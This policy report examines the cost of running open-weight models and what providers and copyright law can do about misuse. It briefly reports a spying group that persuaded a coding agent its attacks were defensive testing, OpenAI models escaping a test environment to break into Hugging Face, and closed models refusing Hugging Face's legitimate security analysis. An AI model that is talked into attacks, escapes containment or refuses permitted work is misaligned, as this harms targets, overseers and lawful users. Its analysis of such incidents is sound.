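|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 1 RTX 5090 | $2,000 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 A100 | $15,000 | 2.3 | 17.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 2 A100s | $30,000 | 3.9 | 30.9 |
| GLM-4.5 (355B) | 6 A100s | $90,000 | 6.5 | 51.5 |
| Kimi K2 (1T) | 16 A100s | $240,000 | 8.7 | 69.3 |

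It is believable that the owner of a larger model must keep it busy for longer to recover the cost. The individual figures are less reliable, mainly because Pan and colleagues compared owning an open-weight model only with renting a closed one. A company that is satisfied with EXAONE could also rent an open-weight model of about the same size. At $0.18 per million tokens, its bill would be $23 a month, so owning the card would save less than $8 a month after electricity, and the card would take about 22 years to pay for itself. Even one hour of a technician's time each month would cost more than the card saved. Pan and colleagues leave out the costs of staff, maintenance and the rest of the computer.

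Their mix of tokens also makes owning the card look better than it would with a typical mix. Providers typically charge 4 to 8 times as much for written tokens as for read ones, according to *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025). Only about 6% of the tokens in an average OpenRouter request are written. With that mix, the company's GPT-5 bill for the same number of tokens would be $228, and the card would take over nine months to pay for itself instead of two. However, the card could process more tokens in a month, because reading is faster than writing.

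On the other hand, Pan and colleagues assume that the 16 chips running Kimi K2 produce only 800 tokens per second in total, or 50 per chip. A well-run server with many simultaneous users could produce much more, so a company with enough demand would recover its money sooner.

Renting a whole accelerator is a middle option. Saturn Cloud's *Inference Provider Comparison Report* puts the price of dedicated accelerators at $4 to $12 an hour each, so the cheapest costs about $2,900 a month. At the lowest market price for Llama 3.3 70B, $0.12 per million tokens, $2,900 buys 24 billion tokens. Renting is cheaper than paying that price only if the renter processes more than 9,000 tokens per second, day and night. The most expensive provider charges about nine times as much for the same model, which lowers the break-even rate to about 1,100 tokens per second.

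### Long agent tasks

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line and basing each step on the results so far. Agents use far more tokens than chats do, so they are a hard test of a home machine's capacity.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a run of that length costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2, and about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. These estimates use the developers' list prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so the true cost may differ.

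A machine that writes 20 tokens per second would need 58 days to write 100 million tokens. No agent writes that much. An agent sends the whole record of its work back to the model at every step, so the model repeatedly rereads the same text. Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, measured this in 26 models that had to turn reports of cyberattacks into working detection rules. Written tokens were only 1.1% to 3.2% of the total. Caches supplied between 4% and 90% of the input, so the hardware did not have to process that text again.

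If AISI's runs had the same proportions, the agent would write 1.1 to 3.2 million tokens, which would take 15 to 44 hours at 20 tokens per second. It would also have to read the uncached input, which would take between about 11 hours and four and a half days at the roughly 238 tokens per second managed by the cluster of four Macs that ran Kimi K3. The whole run would last between one day and six and a half. A private machine with enough memory should be nearer the fast end, because no other users compete for its cache. However, the proportions may not carry over exactly, because AISI's runs are much longer than the tasks that Garg and colleagues set.

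One person can therefore run a long attack at home, though slowly. If the Macs drew one kilowatt, 27 hours of work would use about $4 of electricity, over three times DeepSeek's price for the entire run. DeepSeek's price looks sustainable for an efficient operator. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* gives a cost of $0.009 per million tokens, or $0.90 per 100 million, on a coding-agent workload for a very large cloud company that owns its chips.

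The gap widens with more runs. A thousand runs would cost $1,190 at DeepSeek's price, and a provider could do many of them at once. The Macs would need three years to do them one after another, even at their best speed.

Smaller models may reduce the need for such machines. When Garg and colleagues gave agents enough steps to finish writing detection rules, Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.68 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for Kimi K3, which is about a hundred times as large, and 0.69 for the closed Claude Opus 5. This shows that some agent work of professional value can be done on a gaming card. It does not show that a 27-billion-parameter model could complete AISI's attack, because writing detection rules is defensive work and each task is fairly short.

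### Where people run open-weight models

Providers' own figures suggest that datacentres process a very large volume of open-weight traffic. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that the provider Fireworks claims to process more than 40 trillion tokens a day, and its competitor Together AI more than 400 trillion a month. At its stated rate, Fireworks processes as many tokens in three days as the whole OpenRouter study covered. Together AI also says that its monthly traffic was only 30 billion tokens nine months earlier. An increase of more than 13,000 times is hard to believe unless the company changed what it counts.

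Constellation Research expects companies to adopt open-weight models faster than they start running models themselves, because a provider can handle the hardware and maintenance. The break-even figures support this. Fireworks says that over 95% of its traffic goes to models specialised on customers' own data, so even companies that want their own model often leave the hardware to someone else.

Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. Within that third, models under 15 billion parameters lost share to larger ones. People may have been giving up on small models, or they may have been running them at home, where OpenRouter cannot count their use. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that total use of small models may have grown.

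Internet scans give a partial view of private machines. Ollama, a popular program for running models, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys found 175,108 open Ollama servers in 130 countries. Grouped by type of network, 56% were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home broadband. A different grouping put 32% with the largest cloud companies and 32% on telecom and residential networks. The researchers could not classify 16% to 19%, depending on the method.

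Both groupings show substantial use outside datacentres, but home servers were less dependable. They stored more models and were less often running one when the scan reached them. Of all servers, 13% accounted for 76% of the sightings, and 36% appeared only once. Models of 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common size, and 72% of the quantized formats the scan recorded were 4-bit, as one would expect on ordinary hardware.

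The scan is a poor guide to the total because it misses everyone who left Ollama on its default setting, probably the great majority of users, and may count one home machine several times if its internet address changes. A separate scan in Censys' *Ollama Drama* found 10,600 open servers, many of them at cloud and hosting companies. Together with the providers' figures, the scans suggest that most tokens come from datacentres, while a large and uncounted number of people run small models on their own machines.

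### Size and use together

| | Light use | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| **Small model** (fits on a laptop or gaming card) | Almost anyone can do without a provider. | A company or a determined individual can do without one by buying a few cards. Many will still find a provider cheaper. |
| **Large model** (hundreds of billions of parameters or more) | An enthusiast with tens of thousands of dollars and some patience can do without one. Most people cannot. | Only organisations that can buy or rent many accelerators, and employ people to run them, can do without one. |

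The first cell covers a large share of everyday use. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested small models on a million single-turn questions from real chats and reasoning tests. For 88.7% of the questions, at least one of the models gave a satisfactory answer. A user would not know in advance which model to choose, and the best single model answered 71.4% satisfactorily. Haase and colleagues found that Gemma 3 and Phi-4, with 27 and 14 billion parameters, did well on most of ten office tasks, such as summarising a text or drafting an email, though other AI models graded the results.

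Heavy use of a small model can run without a datacentre. An RTX 5090 graphics card that generates 200 tokens per second produces over 17 million tokens a day, enough for 86,000 messages of about 150 words each. A spammer or propagandist could therefore work from a spare room with one $2,000 card. SentinelLABS points to an even cheaper method, sending the work to other people's open Ollama servers so that the owners pay for the electricity.

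Live conversations need more hardware, because victims expect prompt replies. If each conversation needs 10 tokens per second, the same card can handle only about 20 at once, so a thousand would take 50 cards, or $100,000 of hardware. Better batching would lower that figure. A fraud operation of this size would find it convenient to use a provider, but a profitable one could manage without one.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that the risk of large models being misused lies mainly with well-resourced groups, since running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. The framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.AI, the name Zhipu uses abroad. Z.AI publishes the GLM models, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the hardware figures support the conclusion for anyone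 who wants to run a large model privately, for many users or for months.

The argument is much weaker for occasional use. A customer of an inference provider needs no hardware, and a long agent run costs only $1.19, so the provider's screening is the only barrier to misuse. Someone who wants to avoid that screening can rent bare accelerators and load the weights themselves. One server with eight B300 chips can hold Kimi K3, and at Saturn Cloud's prices eight chips cost $32 to $96 an hour, or roughly $5,000 to $16,000 for a week. A small criminal group could afford that, although it would still depend on the cloud company that owns the machines.

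Groups with more money can buy the server. Under the break-even rule, this is a bad investment if the machine sits idle for most of the year, but a group that values secrecy or guaranteed access may accept that. Governments are the clearest case. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that few states can train their own frontier models but that small and middle powers could control inference, and it recommends open-weight models as insurance against losing access to foreign closed ones. A state that has stored the weights and bought the accelerators can keep running the model whatever its developer, the hosting platforms or commercial providers decide.

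## What cloud and inference providers can be required to do

Someone who wants to run Kimi K3 at full speed, or a smaller model for many thousands of users, will usually rent the computing power. The company that owns the machines can set conditions, and a government can require it to do so. The checks the company can make depend on whether it sells a model's output or time on a machine.

### Serving a model or renting out a machine

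An inference provider loads the weights itself, so it knows which model it is running. Each request includes an API key, a long password that identifies the customer's account, and the provider's machines ordinarily have to read the request's text to answer it. The provider can therefore record what each customer asks for, block particular requests, and stop serving the model to one customer or to everyone.

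A cloud company that rents out bare machines gives the customer control of a server. The customer installs the software, copies in the weights and connects over an encrypted link. The company knows who pays, which chips they rent and for how long, and how much data moves in and out. It normally can't read the prompts or tell which model is running. If a customer rents eight B300 chips and immediately downloads 1,560 GB from Hugging Face, the company might guess that the customer is setting up Kimi K3. But the customer could copy the files from private storage instead, and many ordinary research jobs move that much data.

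Some providers also run weights that customers upload, often fine-tuned versions of public models. These providers could inspect the files but may not know where they came from.

| Measure | Company that serves the model | Company that rents out bare machines |
|---|---|---|
| Identify customers | Can do so | Can do so |
| Keep logs | Account, model, time, and the text of requests and replies | Account, chips, hours and data volumes |
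| Limit use | Tokens per minute or per day | Number of chips and hours |
| Refuse a named model | Can decline to load it | Can forbid it by contract, but can rarely check |
| Close an account | Cuts off the customer's access to the model | Takes back the machine, but the customer may have the weights elsewhere |

### What the measures achieve

Identifying customers matters most, because the other measures apply to accounts and only indirectly to people. If a provider asks only for an email address and a payment card, someone who loses one account can open another within minutes. A stricter provider could ask for a passport or company registration papers, as banks do. When a request comes through a reseller such as OpenRouter, the company running the model may know only that OpenRouter sent it, so a duty to identify customers would have to cover resellers too.

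The effectiveness of rate limits depends heavily on whether providers can identify who is behind each account. The person with 50 ordinary requests a day uses about 320,000 tokens, while one of AISI's simulated network attacks can use 100 million. A limit of 5 million tokens a day would not affect that person and would stretch the attack over 20 days, but an attacker with 20 accounts could still finish in one day. The limit would also restrict software developers who rely on coding agents.

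Logs let a provider notice misuse that no single request would reveal. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to spy on roughly 30 organisations. The group had persuaded the model that it was doing defensive security testing, and the model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic could see this activity because it ran the model. A provider serving Kimi K3 would have the same view, but a company renting the group bare machines would have seen only that its chips were in use. Even with its view of the activity, Anthropic did not stop the group from getting into a small number of its targets.

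A provider has to recognise a named model to refuse it, which is easy when the provider chooses the models it offers. When customers upload their own weights, the provider can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of each file, and compare it with a list. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a fine-tuned or requantized copy wouldn't match. The model's structure is a better clue, because fine-tuning ordinarily doesn't change the number of layers or experts, and few models have 93 layers and 896 experts, as Kimi K3 does. A provider like Fireworks, which mostly serves customised models, would need some check of this kind to enforce a refusal.

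Closing an account works best when no other provider offers the same model. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, nobody else could offer it. But if one provider bans a customer from using GLM-5.3, the customer can switch to another that serves the same weights, often by changing little more than a web address and a key. Providers could share lists of banned customers, but they would need rules on who goes on the list and how to appeal.

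Even a company that controls its own model has trouble with determined customers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes an October report by Anthropic of industrial-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, which involves sending it large volumes of requests and training another model on its output.

### The US proposal on customer identification

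In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to make sure that their foreign resellers did so too. The companies would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

The proposal relied on executive orders from 2021 and 2023. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025 but left the 2021 order in place, and the department had not issued a final rule by mid-2025. Unless it has done so since, no general federal rule requires US cloud companies to check who their customers are, though sanctions law gives them some reason to check because it forbids business with certain people and organisations.

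The proposal would not have fit open-weight models well anyway. It covered services on which customers can run software they choose, which includes rented bare machines but probably not an inference provider's ready-made model. Its reporting requirement applied to training, so a foreign customer who rented eight chips to run Kimi K3 would have had to prove their identity but would not have triggered a report.

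### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published a report on open-weight models that President Biden had requested. The agency found too little evidence to justify restricting the models. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence about the risks, and build the capacity to act if they grew. At that time the US company Meta published some of the strongest open-weight models. By 2026 the leading ones were Chinese, and the debate had widened from misuse to include trade and national security.

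In 2025, parts of the Trump administration were already looking for ways to limit Chinese models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it. It also circulated draft rules against Chinese open-weight models under its powers to protect supply chains. Two security offices considered a public advisory discouraging US companies from using Chinese AI.

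The White House considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. No host can prove that a model with hundreds of billions of weights has no hidden flaw, so many would probably have dropped Chinese models rather than accept the liability. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all these plans.

In June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). Talk of a ban returned after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July.

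The results of a joint British and American government test, published on 23 July, offer support to both sides. On AISI's 32-step simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten, though the testers had switched off those models' outer safeguards. K3 was well behind, but it could sometimes break into a weakly defended network by itself. Woodward and Rogoyski add that K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. When someone uses K3 through a provider, the provider's checks are therefore the main barrier.

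Nearly 200 US startups argued against a ban in letters dated 22 July from the newly formed Little Tech Association. They asked for targeted safeguards instead, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. The hardware figures give this position some support, because most people who use a model as large as K3 will reach it through a provider, which can act against a particular customer without taking the model away from everyone else.

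A larger group of companies published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026) on 24 July. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They accepted that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need capable models too, and that outsiders can find and fix more flaws in a model they can inspect. They wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". These could include checks by providers, though the letter doesn't propose such checks.

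Many of the signatories, including Amazon, Google, CoreWeave, Together AI and Fireworks, would have to carry out such checks, and they also earn money when people run open-weight models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* makes the more general point that a company's source of income helps predict its position. Chip and cloud companies gain from having more models to run, while Anthropic and OpenAI mainly sell access to closed ones.

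Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that increasingly capable open-weight models become harder to control because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release. He is right about the released files, but an inference provider can still withdraw or replace the copy it serves.

OpenAI's position is less clear. The Next Web names OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies that pushed hardest for curbs on Chinese models. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, 2026), and the company joined the industry letter within days. It may have wanted limits on Chinese models in particular, or changed its mind when a ban began to look possible.

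The administration did not impose a ban, and a White House official called reports of one "baseless speculation". In early August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the government's new framework for testing models before release was voluntary and explicitly placed no restrictions on open models after release. The framework did not settle the question of Chinese models. According to Zhou, the government had not put the developers of Chinese open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October, and there is no sign that it did so by early December.

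Restrictions on government purchasing have gone further. The US defence department already bars its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek, and Senator Tom Cotton has proposed a ban on Chinese models for all federal contractors. Such a ban would make some companies drop the models entirely, since that is simpler than proving that nobody used them on a government contract. It would not affect a provider's customers who are not federal contractors.

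### The November 2026 rule on access to chips

The Commerce Department adopted a binding rule on datacentres in November, but it is about chips. The department filed the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, and it took effect on the 19th. It is an "interim final rule", which let the department skip the usual notice and comment period beforehand, as Johnson explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The public can still comment until 19 January 2027.

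The rule closes a gap. Sellers already needed a licence to supply advanced US chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going (Holland & Knight, 2026), but the company could rent the same chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, had held since 2009 that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity over a network, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

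An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a datacentre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or their parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The datacentre's location does not matter, except that the rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it appears to leave out chips that stay in the United States.

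Exporters and datacentres have to investigate who owns and controls their customers. A datacentre also needs a licence if it takes on a covered customer after buying its chips. Datacentres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use. It also adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. US-based companies are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports.

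"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), at one datacentre or across several that work as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so:

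990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 chips

This is a high threshold for anyone who only wants to run a model. Spheron's 32-chip set-up for Kimi K3 would reach about 4% of it. The 60 GB200 chips that could handle a million people's ordinary requests would reach about a fifth, because each counts as roughly two and a half H100s. A real service might need several times as many chips, which could put it over the threshold. The bureau writes that it wants to prevent both the training and running of advanced models, but the threshold hinders training much more.

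The rule also does not restrict the weights, and it deletes an unenforced export-control category that covered some of them. A datacentre in Japan may serve Kimi K3 to any Japanese or American customers, but it would need a licence to rent a thousand H100s to Moonshot, even if Moonshot used them for something unrelated to K3. The ownership checks are a form of customer identification, but a datacentre learns from them where a company is based, not what it does with a model.

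### Foreign providers and private machines

A US rule requiring providers to refuse a model would not bind providers abroad. Moonshot itself sells access to Kimi K3, and other foreign companies can run the same weights. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that restrictions would make the models harder for Americans to examine while everyone else kept using them.

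One response is to attach duties to the chips, as the November rule does. Its licence requirement follows US chips into foreign datacentres and applies again if the chips' use changes. The United States could use the same method to make foreign datacentres identify customers or screen requests, though so far it has not. The method's reach would be considerable because, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China together control about 90% of the computing power that develops and runs frontier AI. But a duty on US chips would not bind a Chinese provider using Chinese chips, so a model like K3 would remain available unless China cooperated.

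If only US providers refused to serve a model, most companies would obey the rule, and many would hesitate to send confidential data to an unfamiliar foreign host. Criminal groups would be more willing to use one. The refusal could therefore hinder lawful users more than the people it was meant to stop.

None of these duties cover privately owned machines. Someone with four Mac Studios can run K3 without an account anywhere. That setup can still do harm when one run is enough, even if it is too slow for heavy use, as is usually argued. Speed is also a weak limit on a group that can buy its own datacentre server. Sellers could record who buys such servers, but the records would become less useful as owners resold the servers.

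### Privacy and the cost to lawful users

Many organisations choose open-weight models because they don't want an outside company to read their data. A duty to keep every prompt would create a large store of medical, legal and commercial secrets. The main obstacle would be the risk of a leak, which would cost much more than the storage. Fireworks claims to process 40 trillion tokens a day, which would take up 160 terabytes before compression at about four bytes per token. A large provider could afford to keep that much data for a while.

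Providers could reduce the risk by logging only the account, model and token count, and by keeping the text only briefly or only when an automatic filter flags it. These records would still reveal a customer running thousands of agents at once, but they could miss a single careful attacker. Some datacentre chips can also encrypt a customer's data while processing it, so even the operator can't read it. A government that required screening would have to decide whether to allow this encryption. If it didn't, hospitals and banks might move to their own machines, which a provider couldn't monitor.

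Filters also block legitimate work. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, Axios reports, so the company used open models that it could run itself. If every provider had been required to apply the same filters, Hugging Face could have done the analysis only on its own hardware. Providers could exempt verified security teams, but they would need proper identity checks, because the group that spied through Anthropic's agent also posed as defenders.

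Refusing a model outright would cost ordinary customers much more than identity checks or limits on very heavy use. DoorDash, the US delivery company, plans to keep sensitive work with a US provider and send routine analysis to Chinese open-weight models because they are far cheaper, according to Fortune (2026). Suhail Doshi, a startup founder and member of the Little Tech Association, predicted that a ban would instantly kill hundreds of companies. Doshi has an interest in the outcome, and startups could move to American open-weight models, but Axios wrote in July that powerful alternatives were still limited. Identity checks would also add expense for providers, and checking documents would be a greater burden for a small provider than for Amazon.

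### Falling hardware needs

Provider duties also become less effective at controlling any particular ability over time, because a model that runs on a single gaming graphics card may match a large model's abilities within a year.

Supporters of provider checks can answer that software makers could use the months of delay to find and fix the flaws that the large model can exploit, before the same ability reaches people whom no provider can monitor. This works when the company can patch the flaw and users install the update. The delay helps less against fraud or propaganda, where there is often nothing to patch.

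The duties would also need regular revision. A rule that applied only to models above a certain number of parameters would soon miss smaller models with the same abilities. A rule based on what a model can do would last longer, but someone would have to test each new model and decide whether a fine-tuned version counted as the same model.

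## Which laws can support a request to remove model weights

Anyone can ask Hugging Face to delete a model, but the request has legal force only if the sender has rights over something in the files or the host risks a penalty for keeping them. Copyright is the obvious place to start because US law provides a standard procedure for copyright removal requests.

### The US copyright notice

A website that stores files for its users may have to pay damages if those files infringe someone's copyright. Section 512 of the US Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), protects the site from such damages if it removes infringing files promptly after a proper notice and closes the accounts of repeat infringers. Lawyers call this protection a safe harbour. The procedure, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* describes it, has four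 steps:

1. The copyright owner, or someone acting for the owner, sends the host a notice that identifies the copyrighted work and the infringing file. The sender states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and declares, under penalty of perjury, that they have authority to act for the owner.
2. The host promptly removes the file and tells the uploader.
3. An uploader who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice. It must include a name, address and telephone number, and the uploader must accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court.
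4. The host restores the file after 10 to 14 business days, unless the sender has sued the uploader in the meantime.

The sender doesn't need a lawyer, a court order or any evidence beyond these statements. The host has little reason to investigate, because it keeps its protection by following the steps. A hobbyist who publishes under a pseudonym may accept the removal rather than reveal a home address to a large company's lawyers. A legally weak notice can therefore keep a model offline. A sender who knowingly makes a false claim can owe damages and legal fees, but someone who sincerely takes one side of an unsettled legal question probably does not.

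A notice covers only the files it identifies, so someone who wanted every version of Qwen removed would have to identify each infringing derivative hosted on Hugging Face and then send notices to every other host. Section 512 does not require hosts to search for further copies, and it does not affect files people have already downloaded.

The safe harbour for hosts also suits inference providers badly, because it covers material stored at a user's direction, whereas an inference provider usually chooses and loads the weights itself. A copyright owner who wanted to stop a provider would normally have to threaten to sue for infringement.

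A host may also refuse. The Copyright Office says that compliance is always voluntary, and that a host which ignores a notice only loses its protection. Refusing became less risky on 25 March 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*. Music companies had won $1 billion from Cox, an internet service provider that kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were downloading songs illegally. The Court overturned the verdict. It held that a company is liable for its users' infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Knowing about the infringement is not enough. Two justices agreed with the result but warned that internet providers now have little reason to comply with the DMCA.

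A model host could use the same argument, since most of what it stores is lawful. Its position would be weaker than Cox's, because it keeps the file on its own servers and delivers it to anyone who asks. Suzanne Hengl, a copyright lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, doubts that the ruling lets platforms safely ignore notices. Large hosts will probably keep responding to them, also because they have users in countries with their own removal laws.

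### Whether anyone owns copyright in weights

A model's maker can use section 512 only if it owns a copyright in the weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that the maker probably does not own one, because US copyright protects only works that a human created. The Copyright Office refuses to register images that a program made from a written prompt. It compares the prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist, since the user chooses what to ask for but the program determines how the picture looks. Developers have a similarly indirect influence on weights. They choose the training data and the method, and an automated process then sets billions of values that no person selects.

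Weights may also fall outside US copyright because of their function. Copyright does not cover a procedure, process or method of operation, however it is written down. Weights are essentially instructions for turning inputs into outputs, so a court could treat them as part of a machine.

Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, under copyright even though people can't easily read it, just as they can't easily read weights. Someone who downloads a model also copies the whole file, as a software pirate does. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights differ from object code because they aren't a mechanical translation of a program that a human wrote line by line.

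A developer could still argue that choosing and arranging the training data was creative, and that the weights deserve protection as a compilation of that data. Henderson and Lemley call this "an uphill battle". Their case against copyright is strong, but they are predicting how courts will rule. Meta sent section 512 notices over its leaked LLaMA weights in 2023, but a host's compliance with such a notice does not settle whether the copyright exists.

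The weakness would matter most if an uploader filed a counter-notice. A US company must register its copyright before it can sue, and the Copyright Office might well refuse to register weights. The company would then struggle to file a lawsuit within 10 to 14 business days of the counter-notice, and the host would restore the file. Foreign works are exempt from the registration rule, so Alibaba could sue more quickly than Meta, though it would have the same trouble proving that it owned a copyright in the weights.

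Makers can also use trade secret law when somebody steals or leaks their weights. If a maker shows that it took reasonable steps to keep the weights secret, it can sue people who knew or should have known that they were using stolen information. A company that published the weights itself has no secret to protect. After a leak, the claim weakens as the files spread to people who had no part in the leak.

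### What the maker's licence allows it to take back

Even if a court recognised copyright in model weights, a maker who had published them under a permissive licence would have little basis for recalling them. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0, a software licence that grants everyone a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to copy, modify and redistribute the work. OpenAI can stop offering the model or license its next one differently, but it cannot use copyright to remove a copy from someone who follows the terms, which mainly require passing on the licence and marking changed files.

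Many open-weight models have stricter licences. These licences may limit commercial use, forbid certain applications or bar the user from training a competing model, according to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*. Meta can end its Llama 3 licence agreement with a user who breaks the terms, and that user must then delete the files. Meta therefore has a clearer basis than OpenAI for requesting removal, but only from someone who breached the terms.

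It is also uncertain whether courts would enforce such terms. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, the maker has to rely on contract law, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who got the file from a friend or a torrent may never have seen the licence. Federal copyright law may override state contract claims that would create something like a copyright where none exists. When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025, no model maker had sued to enforce its terms of use, although some had suspended users' accounts.

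### Claims by the owners of training data

Authors, musicians and photographers claim that model weights contain copies of their works. This claim doesn't depend on whether the model's maker owns any rights in the weights. If it is correct, every download makes another copy, and a host that stores the weights also stores the works. In November 2025, two courts considered within a week of each other whether weights contain such copies.

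The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. GEMA's staff switched off ChatGPT's web search and asked simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were. Andres Guadamuz, a legal scholar at the University of Sussex, finds the results underwhelming in TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*. The longest match was just over 70 words, another was 25, and some were as short as 15.

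On 11 November the Munich Regional Court concluded that the matches between the model's output and the lyrics were too long and complex to be coincidence, so the model must have memorised the lyrics. It held that memorised text is legally a copy, however the computer stores it, because a user can make the words appear again with the right tools. EU law allows some copying for text and data mining, which means analysing works by computer to find patterns. The court accepted that this exception covers preparing works for training, but not keeping them in the finished model.

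The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image model Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training near the end of the case. Because UK copyright law does not govern what happens abroad, it then tried a novel argument based on a rule against importing "infringing copies" into the United Kingdom. On 4 November, the High Court accepted that an imported "article" can be intangible, so a file of weights could count (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But the judge held that a model which "never contains or stores those copies" is not an infringing copy, even if its makers used infringing copies to train it (quoted in Barry Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI*).

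| | GEMA v OpenAI (Munich) | Getty Images v Stability AI (London) |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Lyrics of nine songs | Photographs |
| Evidence about the weights | The model repeated parts of the lyrics when asked | The court found no stored copies |
| Legal question | Is memorised text a reproduction? | Is the model itself an "infringing copy"? |
| Result for the weights | They contain copies | They are not a copy |

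One can accept both results, because a model may contain a song it recites on request but not a photograph it learned from and cannot reproduce. Guadamuz is still right to see a disagreement about what it means to store a work. The Munich court inferred storage from the model's output, an approach that makes a claim against weights much easier to prove.

The same Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, in a case GEMA brought against Suno, a US music-generation company. Suno kept its model on servers in Germany to give German users quick responses. Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered it to stop reproducing six musical works in Germany "by storing parameters", with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court also found that merely offering the model infringed copyright, which Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* calls particularly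 far-reaching. Suno objected that GEMA had steered the model by entering the lyrics and titles, up to 176 times for one song. The court replied that the prompts had specified no melody, harmony or rhythm.

Both Munich cases concerned companies that ran their own models, but the reasoning could affect open weights more severely. OpenAI can respond to the ruling by filtering its output. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* lists filtering, licensing the works and retraining future versions as practical options, because a developer cannot easily remove training data from a finished model. A host that distributes the weights cannot rely on a filter, because downloaders can switch it off, and the host cannot delete one song from the file either. If a court found that an open-weight model had memorised a single chorus, the host might have to remove the whole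 model from its German servers.

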